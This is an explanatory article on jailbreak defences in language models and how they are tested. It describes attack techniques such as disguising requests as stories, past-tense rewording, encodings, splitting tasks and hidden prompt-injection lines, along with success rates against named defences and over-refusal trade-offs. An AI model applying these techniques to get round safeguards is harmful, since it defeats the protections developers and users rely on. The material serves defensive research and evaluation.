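# Defences against jailbreaks: output filters, refusal training, conversation monitoring and rate limits, and how far each one works

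## What is a jailbreak, and where can a defence stop it?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that gets it to give help its developer meant it to refuse. That help ranges from writing abusive text to giving instructions for making a weapon or code for breaking into a computer network. Developers have four main defences. They train the model to refuse harmful requests in many forms, filter its output, moderate whole conversations, and limit or ban users who keep probing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a model fully immune to jailbreaks as probably impossible, so the practical question is how much each defence reduces an attacker's chances and how much it hinders other users.

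### Why a model has to learn to refuse

A language model acquires its abilities by learning to predict text from many sources. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists the public internet, material from partner organisations, and text from users, trainers and researchers. OpenAI filters out some harmful material before training, but removing chemistry or computer security would also remove what chemists and security engineers want from the model.

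Learning to predict text does not teach a model to treat a question about poisons differently from a question about cakes. Developers teach it which requests to decline in further training. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) takes as its baseline a "helpful-only" assistant, which its developer has trained to answer every request. Safeguards are whatever the developer adds to this baseline.

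Safeguards limit what a model will do but leave its underlying ability in place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two forms. Fable, the public form, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures for a similar gap. On a test of writing proof-of-concept exploits (small programs that show a software flaw to be usable), Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks without special access and 92% under an access programme for vetted security teams. A jailbreak is an attempt to get more of that restricted ability without being vetted.

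A developer could in principle leave such abilities out, but many of them are dual use, meaning they serve both attack and defence. In a post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of scanning a codebase for vulnerabilities, which is routine work for a defender but can also be the first step of an intrusion. The difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A model usually has only the text of the conversation as evidence of this, and any user can claim to have permission.

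A harmless example shows how a jailbreak works. Suppose a publisher trains a model for a children's quiz app never to give away an answer. A child asks for the capital of Mongolia, and the model declines. The child then asks for a bedtime story in which a traveller gets off a train in that city and reads the name on the station sign. The model writes the story and includes the name "Ulaanbaatar". The child wanted the same fact both times, but the second request looked like a storytelling task, and the publisher's training had covered only direct questions.

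Companies define "jailbreak" differently. OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts that get around the model's refusal training, and measures them on the model alone, with its other production safeguards switched off. Anthropic's definition covers bypassing any safeguard, including separate filters. Two "jailbreak rates" can therefore come from tests of quite different systems.

### Prompt injection, and the reach of a jailbreak

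In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is a third party who wrote text that the model reads while working for someone else. The Record, a security news outlet, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV with an instruction to approve it for interview. The recruiter's AI system should read that line only as part of the document, but it may obey it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explains that a model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Instructions and data reach it as one stream. The NCSC therefore recommends thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can trick into using its powers on the outsider's behalf. Usage is loose here too, since OpenAI also calls a user's attempt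 to override the developer's instructions "direct" prompt injection. The distinction matters for defence because the user in the CV case, the recruiter, is the victim, so banning their account would not protect anyone.

A narrow jailbreak works on one request or one small kind of request, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attack testing at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts a one-off toxic reply with a method that an attacker can reuse to get accurate harmful information.

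Developers worry most about a reusable jailbreak because they expect serious harm to require many exchanges with the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumes that a person without expertise would need dozens of answers, over weeks or months, to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI similarly expects a serious hacking operation to take dozens to hundreds of turns, which means much more work for the attacker if every turn needs its own jailbreak. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker against threats for which a small amount of guidance would be enough.

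A universal jailbreak is also of little use if it spoils the answers. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "highly effective" only if the answers stay as detailed and accurate as the unprotected model's, and many jailbreaks fall short of this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that some jailbreaks cut a model's score on a set of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But defenders cannot count on that loss. In its own search, OpenAI found a universal jailbreak that, with blocking switched off, left GPT-5.6 Sol solving 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

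The number of universal jailbreaks therefore depends on how strictly a tester defines "universal". Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that turns any question into a prompt whose answer matches what unrestricted access would give. Anthropic treats universality and quality as matters of degree, and breadth is one of four factors in its draft severity scale.

### The path of a request

In a well-defended commercial system, a user's disguised request for help making a toxin can go through six checks, which do not all use the same evidence.

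The account check relies on a user's identity and past conduct. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper verifies identities so that a banned user cannot simply open another account. OpenAI sets a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and allows more to biologists and security professionals it has vetted. The check has no information about the user's next request, so it lets through new accounts with no history and stolen accounts with a good history.

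Next, an input check examines the request. It is usually a classifier, a model that scores how likely text is to be harmful. In Clymer and colleagues' design, it rejects a harmful request and logs the incident before the main model processes it. Because the check runs before there is an answer to examine, it can miss a harmful request that is disguised well enough to look harmless.

The request then reaches the protected model, where refusal training acts. The model can use the whole conversation, and it has an advantage over a small filter because it must interpret a disguised request to answer it usefully. But attackers can tune their text to mislead this particular model, and the model ordinarily has no record of what the same person asked in earlier, separate conversations. OpenAI trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, hoping that the two will not fail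 on the same inputs.

An output filter works while the answer is being written, since chatbots send their text to the user piece by piece. In OpenAI's newest arrangement for higher-risk uses, small classifiers read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the content, then either stops or resumes it. A broader system scans all conversations in two tiers. First, a fast classifier checks only whether the text is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower language model called the "safety reasoner" sorts it by type of threat and blocks high-risk answers.

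An output filter examines the answer, so an attacker must disguise the answer as well as the question. Attackers in Anthropic's tests did this by having the model write in innocent-sounding code words. An exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with the request, catches some of these disguised answers. It does little against decomposition, in which the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

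Conversation-level moderation judges all the turns together, so it can address harmful requests split across messages in one conversation. OpenAI's evaluations for self-harm and violence include conversations in which no single message reveals the intent, but the whole conversation does. This kind of moderation covers only one conversation at a time, while OpenAI's threat model for cyberattacks includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

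Later review happens after the answer has been sent, so it can use slower, more powerful classifiers and look for patterns across many conversations. At OpenAI, the consequences for an account range from extra monitoring to tighter blocking, suspension or a ban. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a user may send in a given time, is a similar but cruder tool that requires no judgement about content. Review cannot take back an answer, so its value depends on the attacker needing more answers, and on being able to tell users apart. Many people may use a model through one business customer's account, so OpenAI lets the customer attach an identifier to each end user's traffic.

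The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these measures by purpose. Access safeguards keep attackers away from the system, system safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful help, and maintenance safeguards keep both working as new attacks appear.

### Who attacks, and with what access

Under the same guidance, developers should state which attackers they have in mind, because a defence that stops a casual user may not stop a funded team. A casual user copies a trick from the internet and gives up after a few minutes. A skilled individual invents new techniques and may spend days on them. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a reported jailbreak, which puts a rough price on that work of $520 an hour if a good universal jailbreak takes about 50 hours. A funded team has staff and can use software to search for attacks automatically. OpenAI put more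 than 700,000 GPU-hours into such a search against its own GPT-5.6 defences, and its list of possible cyberattackers includes criminal operations and mid-tier states.

Skill at jailbreaking is separate from skill at causing harm. Clymer and colleagues model a "novice" with little experience in the dangerous field and less than $30,000 to spend. This person may still be good at prompting, or may download a jailbreak published by someone more skilled. For weapons, Anthropic considers published jailbreaks the most important route to close. The difficulty of jailbreaking a model can also depend on the subject of the request. Davies reports that testers took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the gap to where companies had invested.

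An attacker with black-box access, such as an ordinary customer, can only send inputs and read outputs. Testers often get more information about the system, which is called grey-box access. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed outside testers the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels in real time, which real attackers would not have. The number of hours testers take to break a system under these conditions therefore probably understates the work an outsider would face.

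Someone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can avoid or undo these defences. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a thief might copy those of others. Input checks, output filters, account reviews and rate limits all run on the developer's servers, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, but further training can undo them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore treats protecting the weights as part of the defence against misuse, and Davies notes that attackers who can alter the weights can remove any guardrail.

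### Thresholds, misses and false positives

A classifier scores each request or answer, and the defence blocks those that score at or above a chosen threshold. A miss is a harmful request or answer that the defence lets through, and a false positive is a harmless one that it blocks. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false positives.

The invented figures below show one classifier at three settings, on a day with 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones.

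| Block when the score exceeds | Harmful requests blocked | Misses | False positives | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 98 | 2 | 2,000 | 5% |

At its strictest setting, the classifier catches 98% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. Harmless requests are so much more common that they make up about 19 of every 20 blocked requests. Moving from the middle setting to the strictest catches eight more harmful requests and blocks 1,800 more harmless ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm those eight requests could have led to.

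Developers of real systems face the same choice. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably benign. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company argues that the margin also makes jailbreaks less harmful, because a technique that only just gets past the classifier reaches material that was unlikely to be dangerous. By contrast, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic, which would mean 50 false positives in the table.

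Misses are harder to count because nobody has a full list of the harmful requests that got through, so developers estimate them using test sets. In one test set, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 missed 5.2% of the high-risk biology examples and 19.4% of the cybersecurity examples. OpenAI filled that set with hard and borderline cases, so the rates on everyday traffic could be quite different.

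The table also assumes that users send the same requests whatever the threshold. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and changes the attack in response. Davies reported in December 2025 that the institute's testers had jailbroken every model they had tried.

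## How is a defence tested, and why do published figures disagree?

Developers test a defence by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. The testers take a list of harmful requests and try to get the protected model to answer them. A grader, which can be a person or another model, then labels the answers that give harmful help. Changing the attacks, the requests or the grader can greatly change the result for the same system.

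*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no separate filters. About 14% succeeded in the first test and 86% in the second, which used a later version of the model. The first set of attacks came from people who had been trying to get past filters and had probably changed the questions so much that little harm was left in them. Even a helpful-only model gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these attacks. For the second set, the researchers removed every prompt that failed on a helpful-only model and counted less detailed answers as successes.

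### What the numbers count

Most papers report an attack success rate, but they don't all calculate it the same way. A rate per attempt is the share of attempts that got harmful help, while a rate per request is the share of harmful requests that testers got answered at least once. Anthropic also counts serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, and the UK AI Security Institute reports how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak.

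Suppose testers try to get a chatbot to help with ten harmful requests. They send 1,000 messages for each request, and 60 of the 10,000 messages get harmful help. Those 60 successes cover eight of the ten requests. Most use one technique, which an expert found after 40 hours and which works on all eight.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate per attempt | 60 of 10,000 messages | 0.6% |
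| Attack success rate per request | 8 of 10 requests | 80% |
| Serious vulnerabilities per thousand queries | 1 technique in 10,000 messages | 0.1 |
| Expert hours to a universal jailbreak | Time until the expert found it | 40 hours |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the defence stops 99.4% of attacks, and a critic that it fails on 80% of harmful requests. If beginners then made another 10,000 unsuccessful attempts, the rate per attempt would fall to 0.3% and the vulnerability rate to 0.05, even though the defence had not changed. The other two figures would stay the same.

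The rate per request depends heavily on how many tries the testers allow. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a paper by Huang and colleagues. They reported 89% success for their own attack and 31% for an established one, but they drew 392 answers per request for their own attack and only one for the other. With 392 tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance overall.

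Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model from Meta. They turned up the randomness of its answers and sent each request 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, the best scored 88%. The two studies used different graders, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

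Counting vulnerabilities per thousand queries adjusts for some systems receiving more testing than others. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons-related questions. They exclude queries from users whom the filters rarely blocked, since those users may not have been attempting attacks. They report 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries for an older filter system (0.019 per thousand) and one in 198,000 for their newest (0.005 per thousand). With so few discoveries, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

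The hours experts need to break a defence are a closer measure of the effort an attacker would need, but they vary with the expert, and testers in Anthropic's programme reported their own hours. Two of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested had nearly identical vulnerability rates, but testers found vulnerabilities faster on average in one of them. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for that system, but testers with more expertise outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

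Results also depend on which requests are tested. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, only four reports got past the defence on the hardest of ten questions, while more than 30 did on the easiest. Some lists also contain requests that are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found one that included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers this question has not failed, but the test counts the answer as a successful attack.

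### Known attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest test is to replay a fixed set of known jailbreaks. This is easy to repeat and can show that an update has made a system vulnerable to an old attack again, but it is poor evidence about new attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. The filter stopped every attack that added a string of odd characters to the prompt, but none of 100 attacks written in fluent sentences. A developer who tested only the first kind would have reported that the filter stopped every attack.

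An adaptive attacker chooses and tunes a method for each defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used automated search and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

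The developers of most of the twelve defences had claimed near-zero attack success rates. MetaSecAlign's developers, for instance, had reported a rate of 2% on a benchmark's ready-made attacks, and Data Sentinel's had reported that it missed almost no attacks. The researchers tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and the other ten against prompt injection.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
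|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more for each |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check the attacker is assumed not to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

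Fixed attacks can make even a model with no added defence look safer than it is. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted all of the benchmark's ready-made injections without such a defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases.

Together, the contestants did better than the search. On the 29 combinations of defence and model that both had attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants in 100%, where a success by any one contestant was enough. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

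The contest's results look quite different when counted per attempt. MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1%, with no defence, to 0.4%. It still failed by the standard of Nasr and colleagues, who consider a defence robust only if no adaptive attack defeats it.

These results are strong evidence against trusting tests that use fixed attacks. They are weaker evidence about the jailbreak defences of today's commercial chatbots, because the researchers tested ten of the twelve defences only on prompt injection and mostly attacked the defences one at a time. Nasr and colleagues also warn against using these figures to rank the twelve, since the benchmarks differed.

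They ask developers to attack their own defences as hard as they can, with large computing budgets and methods designed for each defence. Surviving an automated attack should be a minimum requirement, because it cannot prove that a defence is sound. They want companies to hire human attackers and tell them how the defence works, and they want academics to release defences in a form that others can easily attack. They also warn against relying on automated graders, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand.

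### Who decides that an answer is harmful?

In older research on fooling image classifiers, success was easy to recognise because the model mislabelled the picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that jailbreaks lack such a clear test. People disagree about which text is harmful. Attackers can also type anything, so under a strict rule, getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user pasted in would count as a jailbreak. Companies also change their models without notice, which can prevent other researchers from repeating a test.

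Anthropic grades jailbroken answers against a rubric. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, a helpful-only model answers each test question, and another model turns those answers into a checklist of the key details they contain. A grader model then counts how many of these details appear in a jailbroken answer and compares the score with the unguarded model's average. In the bounty programme, an answer passed if it scored at least half that average. If the unguarded model averaged 12 points on a question, an answer needed at least six to pass.

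Results depend heavily on the pass mark. When answers needed half the unguarded model's detail to pass, nine of the programme's 113 reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions, but when they needed full detail, none succeeded on more than five. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers had mostly exploited the grading rubric. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got answers that scored points through sheer length.

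Other tests simply ask a model whether an answer is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its errors affect the result:

reported rate = (share of harmful answers it catches × true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly counts × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems each give harmful help in half of all attacks, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the reported rates are 60% and 46%, which makes the second system look clearly safer. This happens if the grader catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly counts 30% of its harmless ones as harmful, but catches 76% of the second system's harmful answers and wrongly counts 16% of its harmless ones.

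Graders sometimes miss harmful answers and sometimes flag harmless ones. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that three general-purpose models used as graders caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers. Adding one sentence of refusal before the harmful text often changed their verdicts. Graders that miss so many harmful answers make a defence look stronger than it is.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents the opposite error, using more than 6,000 human labels. Several widely used graders did little better than chance at separating harmful answers from harmless ones. Another automated grader had already marked every answer in this test as harmful, so the test left out the plain refusals that are easy to judge. The finding still matters for attacks that try thousands of times and stop at the first apparent success, because each try adds another chance of a grading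 error. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for these errors.

A grader can also decline to score an answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main grader did this for 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from the attacks that worked best. Counting these as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the defences. The researchers instead gave the 240 answers to a second grader from another company, which judged 167 of them harmful. One of the researchers then labelled 618 answers, most of them hard cases, without seeing the automated labels. The automated grading had flagged only 69% of the answers that this researcher considered harmful.

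Rando and colleagues also point out that a developer may build the grader, or something close to it, into the defence. The defence then blocks whatever the grader would have counted as harmful, so it gets a perfect score even if it lets through harmful outputs that the grader misses.

A shared procedure would remove some of these differences and make scores easier to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) aims to provide a complete evaluation process that others can reproduce. Such a process would not settle what counts as harm, and a fixed benchmark cannot replace testing with attackers who adapt to the defence.

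### When the jailbreak works but the answer is poor

A model can comply with a harmful request but give a wrong answer. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted such answers as harmful because they were judging compliance rather than accuracy. A wrong answer may be useless to someone following instructions in a laboratory.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) therefore separates the rate at which a jailbreak gets past refusals from the quality of what comes back. The "tax" is the fraction of the unguarded model's performance that the jailbreak destroys:

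jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

The drop on PhD-level science questions mentioned earlier comes from Cunningham and colleagues' tests of Claude Opus 4. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another, which are taxes of about 56% and 34%. The questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, only slightly below the model's score under the first jailbreak. Both jailbreaks split up the request and made the model disguise its answer, which gave it extra work on top of the science.

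Newer models lose less accuracy to the extra work a jailbreak adds. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The strongest automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. One reason is that the larger models can decode disguised questions that Haiku cannot.

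The loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning than on questions of recall, and it averaged 40% in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent on a longer task. The questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on poor answers as a safeguard. That seems right, since an attacker can choose the jailbreak that reduces answer quality least.

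### Should a test assume the strongest attacker?

Testers often have grey-box access and other advantages that real attackers lack. Anthropic described its system to the people in Sharma and colleagues' programme, told them which of their answers had passed and let them try again. A novice trying to make a weapon would have nobody to say which answers were good. Some of the automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* received the filter's confidence score after every try, and the researchers assumed that attackers had ample computing power. Real attackers also risk losing their accounts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries frequently led to suspensions. Success rates from such tests may therefore overstate what most attackers would achieve.

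Nasr and colleagues reply that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works, a principle from nineteenth-century cryptography. Designs leak, and a single skilled attacker can publish a method for others to copy. Their results also suggest that secrecy gives limited protection. Against MELON, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time on one model without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. The contestants beat every defence without knowing which ones they faced, or whether they faced any.

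This is a good reason not to rely on a defence that has faced only weak attackers, but worst-case results are not the only useful ones. Nasr and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence is to break, so a defence that falls in ten minutes and one that takes 100 expert hours would both count as failures. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Rando and colleagues note that some researchers think a system may be secure enough if it only makes a successful attack unlikely.

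The right test depends on the harm. If one capable group with a universal jailbreak could cause a disaster, the developer needs to know whether the strongest attackers get through and how long they take. For abusive messages, where most attackers are casual and each success does limited damage, the success rate per attempt is more informative. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify the attackers, the requests and what counts as success before they measure anything. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a 5% attack success rate comes from beginners trying once each or experts trying a thousand times each.

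## Does training on many forms of a harmful request make refusals hold?

Training on many forms of a harmful request makes a model much more likely to refuse those forms and similar ones. It protects less well against disguises unlike the training examples. Several research teams reported that attacks very rarely succeeded after such training, but a different attack, or the same attack run again on the retrained model, later succeeded.

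### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs harmful requests with refusals and adjusts the model's weights to make those refusals more likely. Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the safe ones. They also include harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse too much.

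Developers cannot list every wording of every harmful request, so they rely on the model to generalise from a few examples of each. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early explanation of why this fails, which it called mismatched generalisation. A model is trained on a very wide range of text, including rare languages and computer formats, but its safety examples cover a much narrower range. It may therefore understand an unusual request well enough to answer it without having learned to refuse requests of that kind.

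A more capable model can understand harmful requests in more forms, so its developer has more forms to defend against. One test of this used a standard encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand most of the encoded requests, so it gave almost no harmful help. The more capable GPT-4 could read them, and it answered 34% of 32 harmful requests.

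Wei and colleagues attribute other failures to competing objectives. Developers train a model to be safe, but also to follow instructions and continue text naturally. An attacker can add harmless-looking instructions that make a refusal an unnatural reply. More safety examples may not fix this, because the conflict comes from what the developer rewards.

Training against one kind of attack did not protect against others. Anthropic appeared to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. The model even refused a harmless request presented as role play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the study's other attacks succeeded.

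### Why a developer cannot cover every form

Suppose a child using the children's quiz app described earlier knows 20 ways of disguising a question, such as putting it in a story, a poem or a translation exercise. The publisher could write training examples for all 20, but the child can also combine them, for example by translating a poem and putting the translation in a story. Applying three disguises in order, with repeats allowed, gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 forms of each question. An app with 200 questions would need 1.6 million examples to cover each form once, and a twenty-first disguise would raise the number of forms per question to 9,261.

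There are too many forms of a harmful request for a developer to train a model on each one. That would not be necessary if the model learned to recognise the underlying request in any form. The developer therefore depends on the model also refusing forms that were not in its training data.

Combining jailbreak techniques made them more effective in Wei and colleagues' tests. Three simple techniques succeeded on 22%, 25% and 34% of requests to GPT-4 when used alone. Together they succeeded on 56%, and adding further techniques raised this to 94%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also examines the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed when combined.

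### A change of tense

A disguise can also be very slight. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 rewordings per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them got harmful help. They also tried the future tense. GPT-4 graded the responses for the figures below.

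| Model | Direct request | Past tense, 20 tries | Future tense, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |

A single past-tense rewording worked on GPT-4o for 57% of requests, so repeated tries do not explain the result. The success rate on GPT-4o after 20 tries depended somewhat on how responses were graded. It was 65% with Llama-3 70B as the grader and 73% with a set of simple rules.

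Odd strings of characters that researchers had tuned on another model worked for 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to GPT-4o. OpenAI seems to have defended GPT-4o against these strings but not against requests reworded in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. They also point out that refusals tend to carry over from one language to another, so it is hard to predict which changes of wording will matter.

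"Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?" also tests whether further training can stop GPT-3.5 Turbo from answering harmful requests reworded in the past tense. The researchers retrained the model on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, along with ordinary conversations. They then tested it on 50 other harmful requests. To check whether it had also begun refusing harmless requests, they counted its refusals of 100 such requests on similar topics.

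| Share of refusals in the added training | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Every mixture contained 394 refusals. Only the number of ordinary conversations changed, from roughly 900 in the last row to 19,000 in the 2% row. The same refusals therefore did much more damage when the model trained on fewer ordinary conversations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data could improve the trade-off.

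Training the model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense carried over to new topics, since the 50 test requests were not in the training data. However, the test requests were also in the past tense, so the result gives no evidence about other ways of rewording a request. A developer would also have to know that past-tense requests get around refusals before training a model to refuse them.

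### Collecting attacks and generating new ones

One way to find unknown disguises is to look at what users already do. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a search through two large collections of real chatbot conversations with users who had not been told to attack anything. The researchers found about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics and grouped them into 5,688 clusters. They then had language models apply two to seven tactics at a time to plain harmful requests.

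The resulting set of about 262,000 requests and answers has four parts: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained versions of a small Llama 2 model on different parts, together with general training data. They tested these versions on new requests from their own method and on jailbreak templates written by others.

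| Safety examples in training | Plain harmful requests answered | Disguised requests answered, same method | Outside templates answered | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Harmful only, plain and disguised | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |

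Training on plain harmful requests did little to make the model refuse disguised ones, and training only on disguised requests left it answering about a fifth of the plain ones. When the training data included no harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, which suggests that it had partly learned to refuse anything written in that style. That shortcut also worked less well on jailbreak templates from outside the training set.

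The version trained on all four parts did best overall, but it still answered 14.0% of the outside templates, compared with 1.7% of disguised requests from the researchers' own method. A test drawn from the same source as the training data can therefore make the protection look much broader than it is. The training set was tiny compared with the number of possible attacks. The full set contains 82,728 disguised harmful requests, while there are about 31 billion ways to choose three of the 5,688 clusters, although many of those combinations would be similar.

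Language models can also generate varied attacks. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used a grid that paired ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack. One language model repeatedly altered existing attacks to fit a chosen square, and another kept whichever attack produced the more harmful answer. Filling the grid required different attacks, so the search continued after it had found one that worked.

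They filled 15 such grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, giving 1,500 prompts. They trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 grids and tested it on the other three, where the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. The success rate of PAIR, a separate automated attack, fell from 14% to 0%. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

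The 0.3% success rate came from attacks aimed at the model before retraining. When Samvelyan and colleagues ran the whole search again on the retrained model, 39% of the new attacks succeeded. This is still a large improvement on 92%, and they expect further rounds of attack and training to help.

### Making the attacker part of the training

Adversarial training builds this renewed search into the training itself. Its aim can be written as a "min-max" problem:

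min over *θ* of E[ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *a*(*x*)) ]

Here *x* is a harmful request, *a* is a disguise from the set *A* available to the attacker, and *θ* stands for the model's weights. *L* measures how harmful the model's answer is, and E is the average over requests. The attacker picks the disguise that gets the most harmful answer to each request, and the developer picks the weights that minimise the average harm in those worst cases. A usable version must also penalise unhelpful answers to harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refused everything would be a perfect solution.

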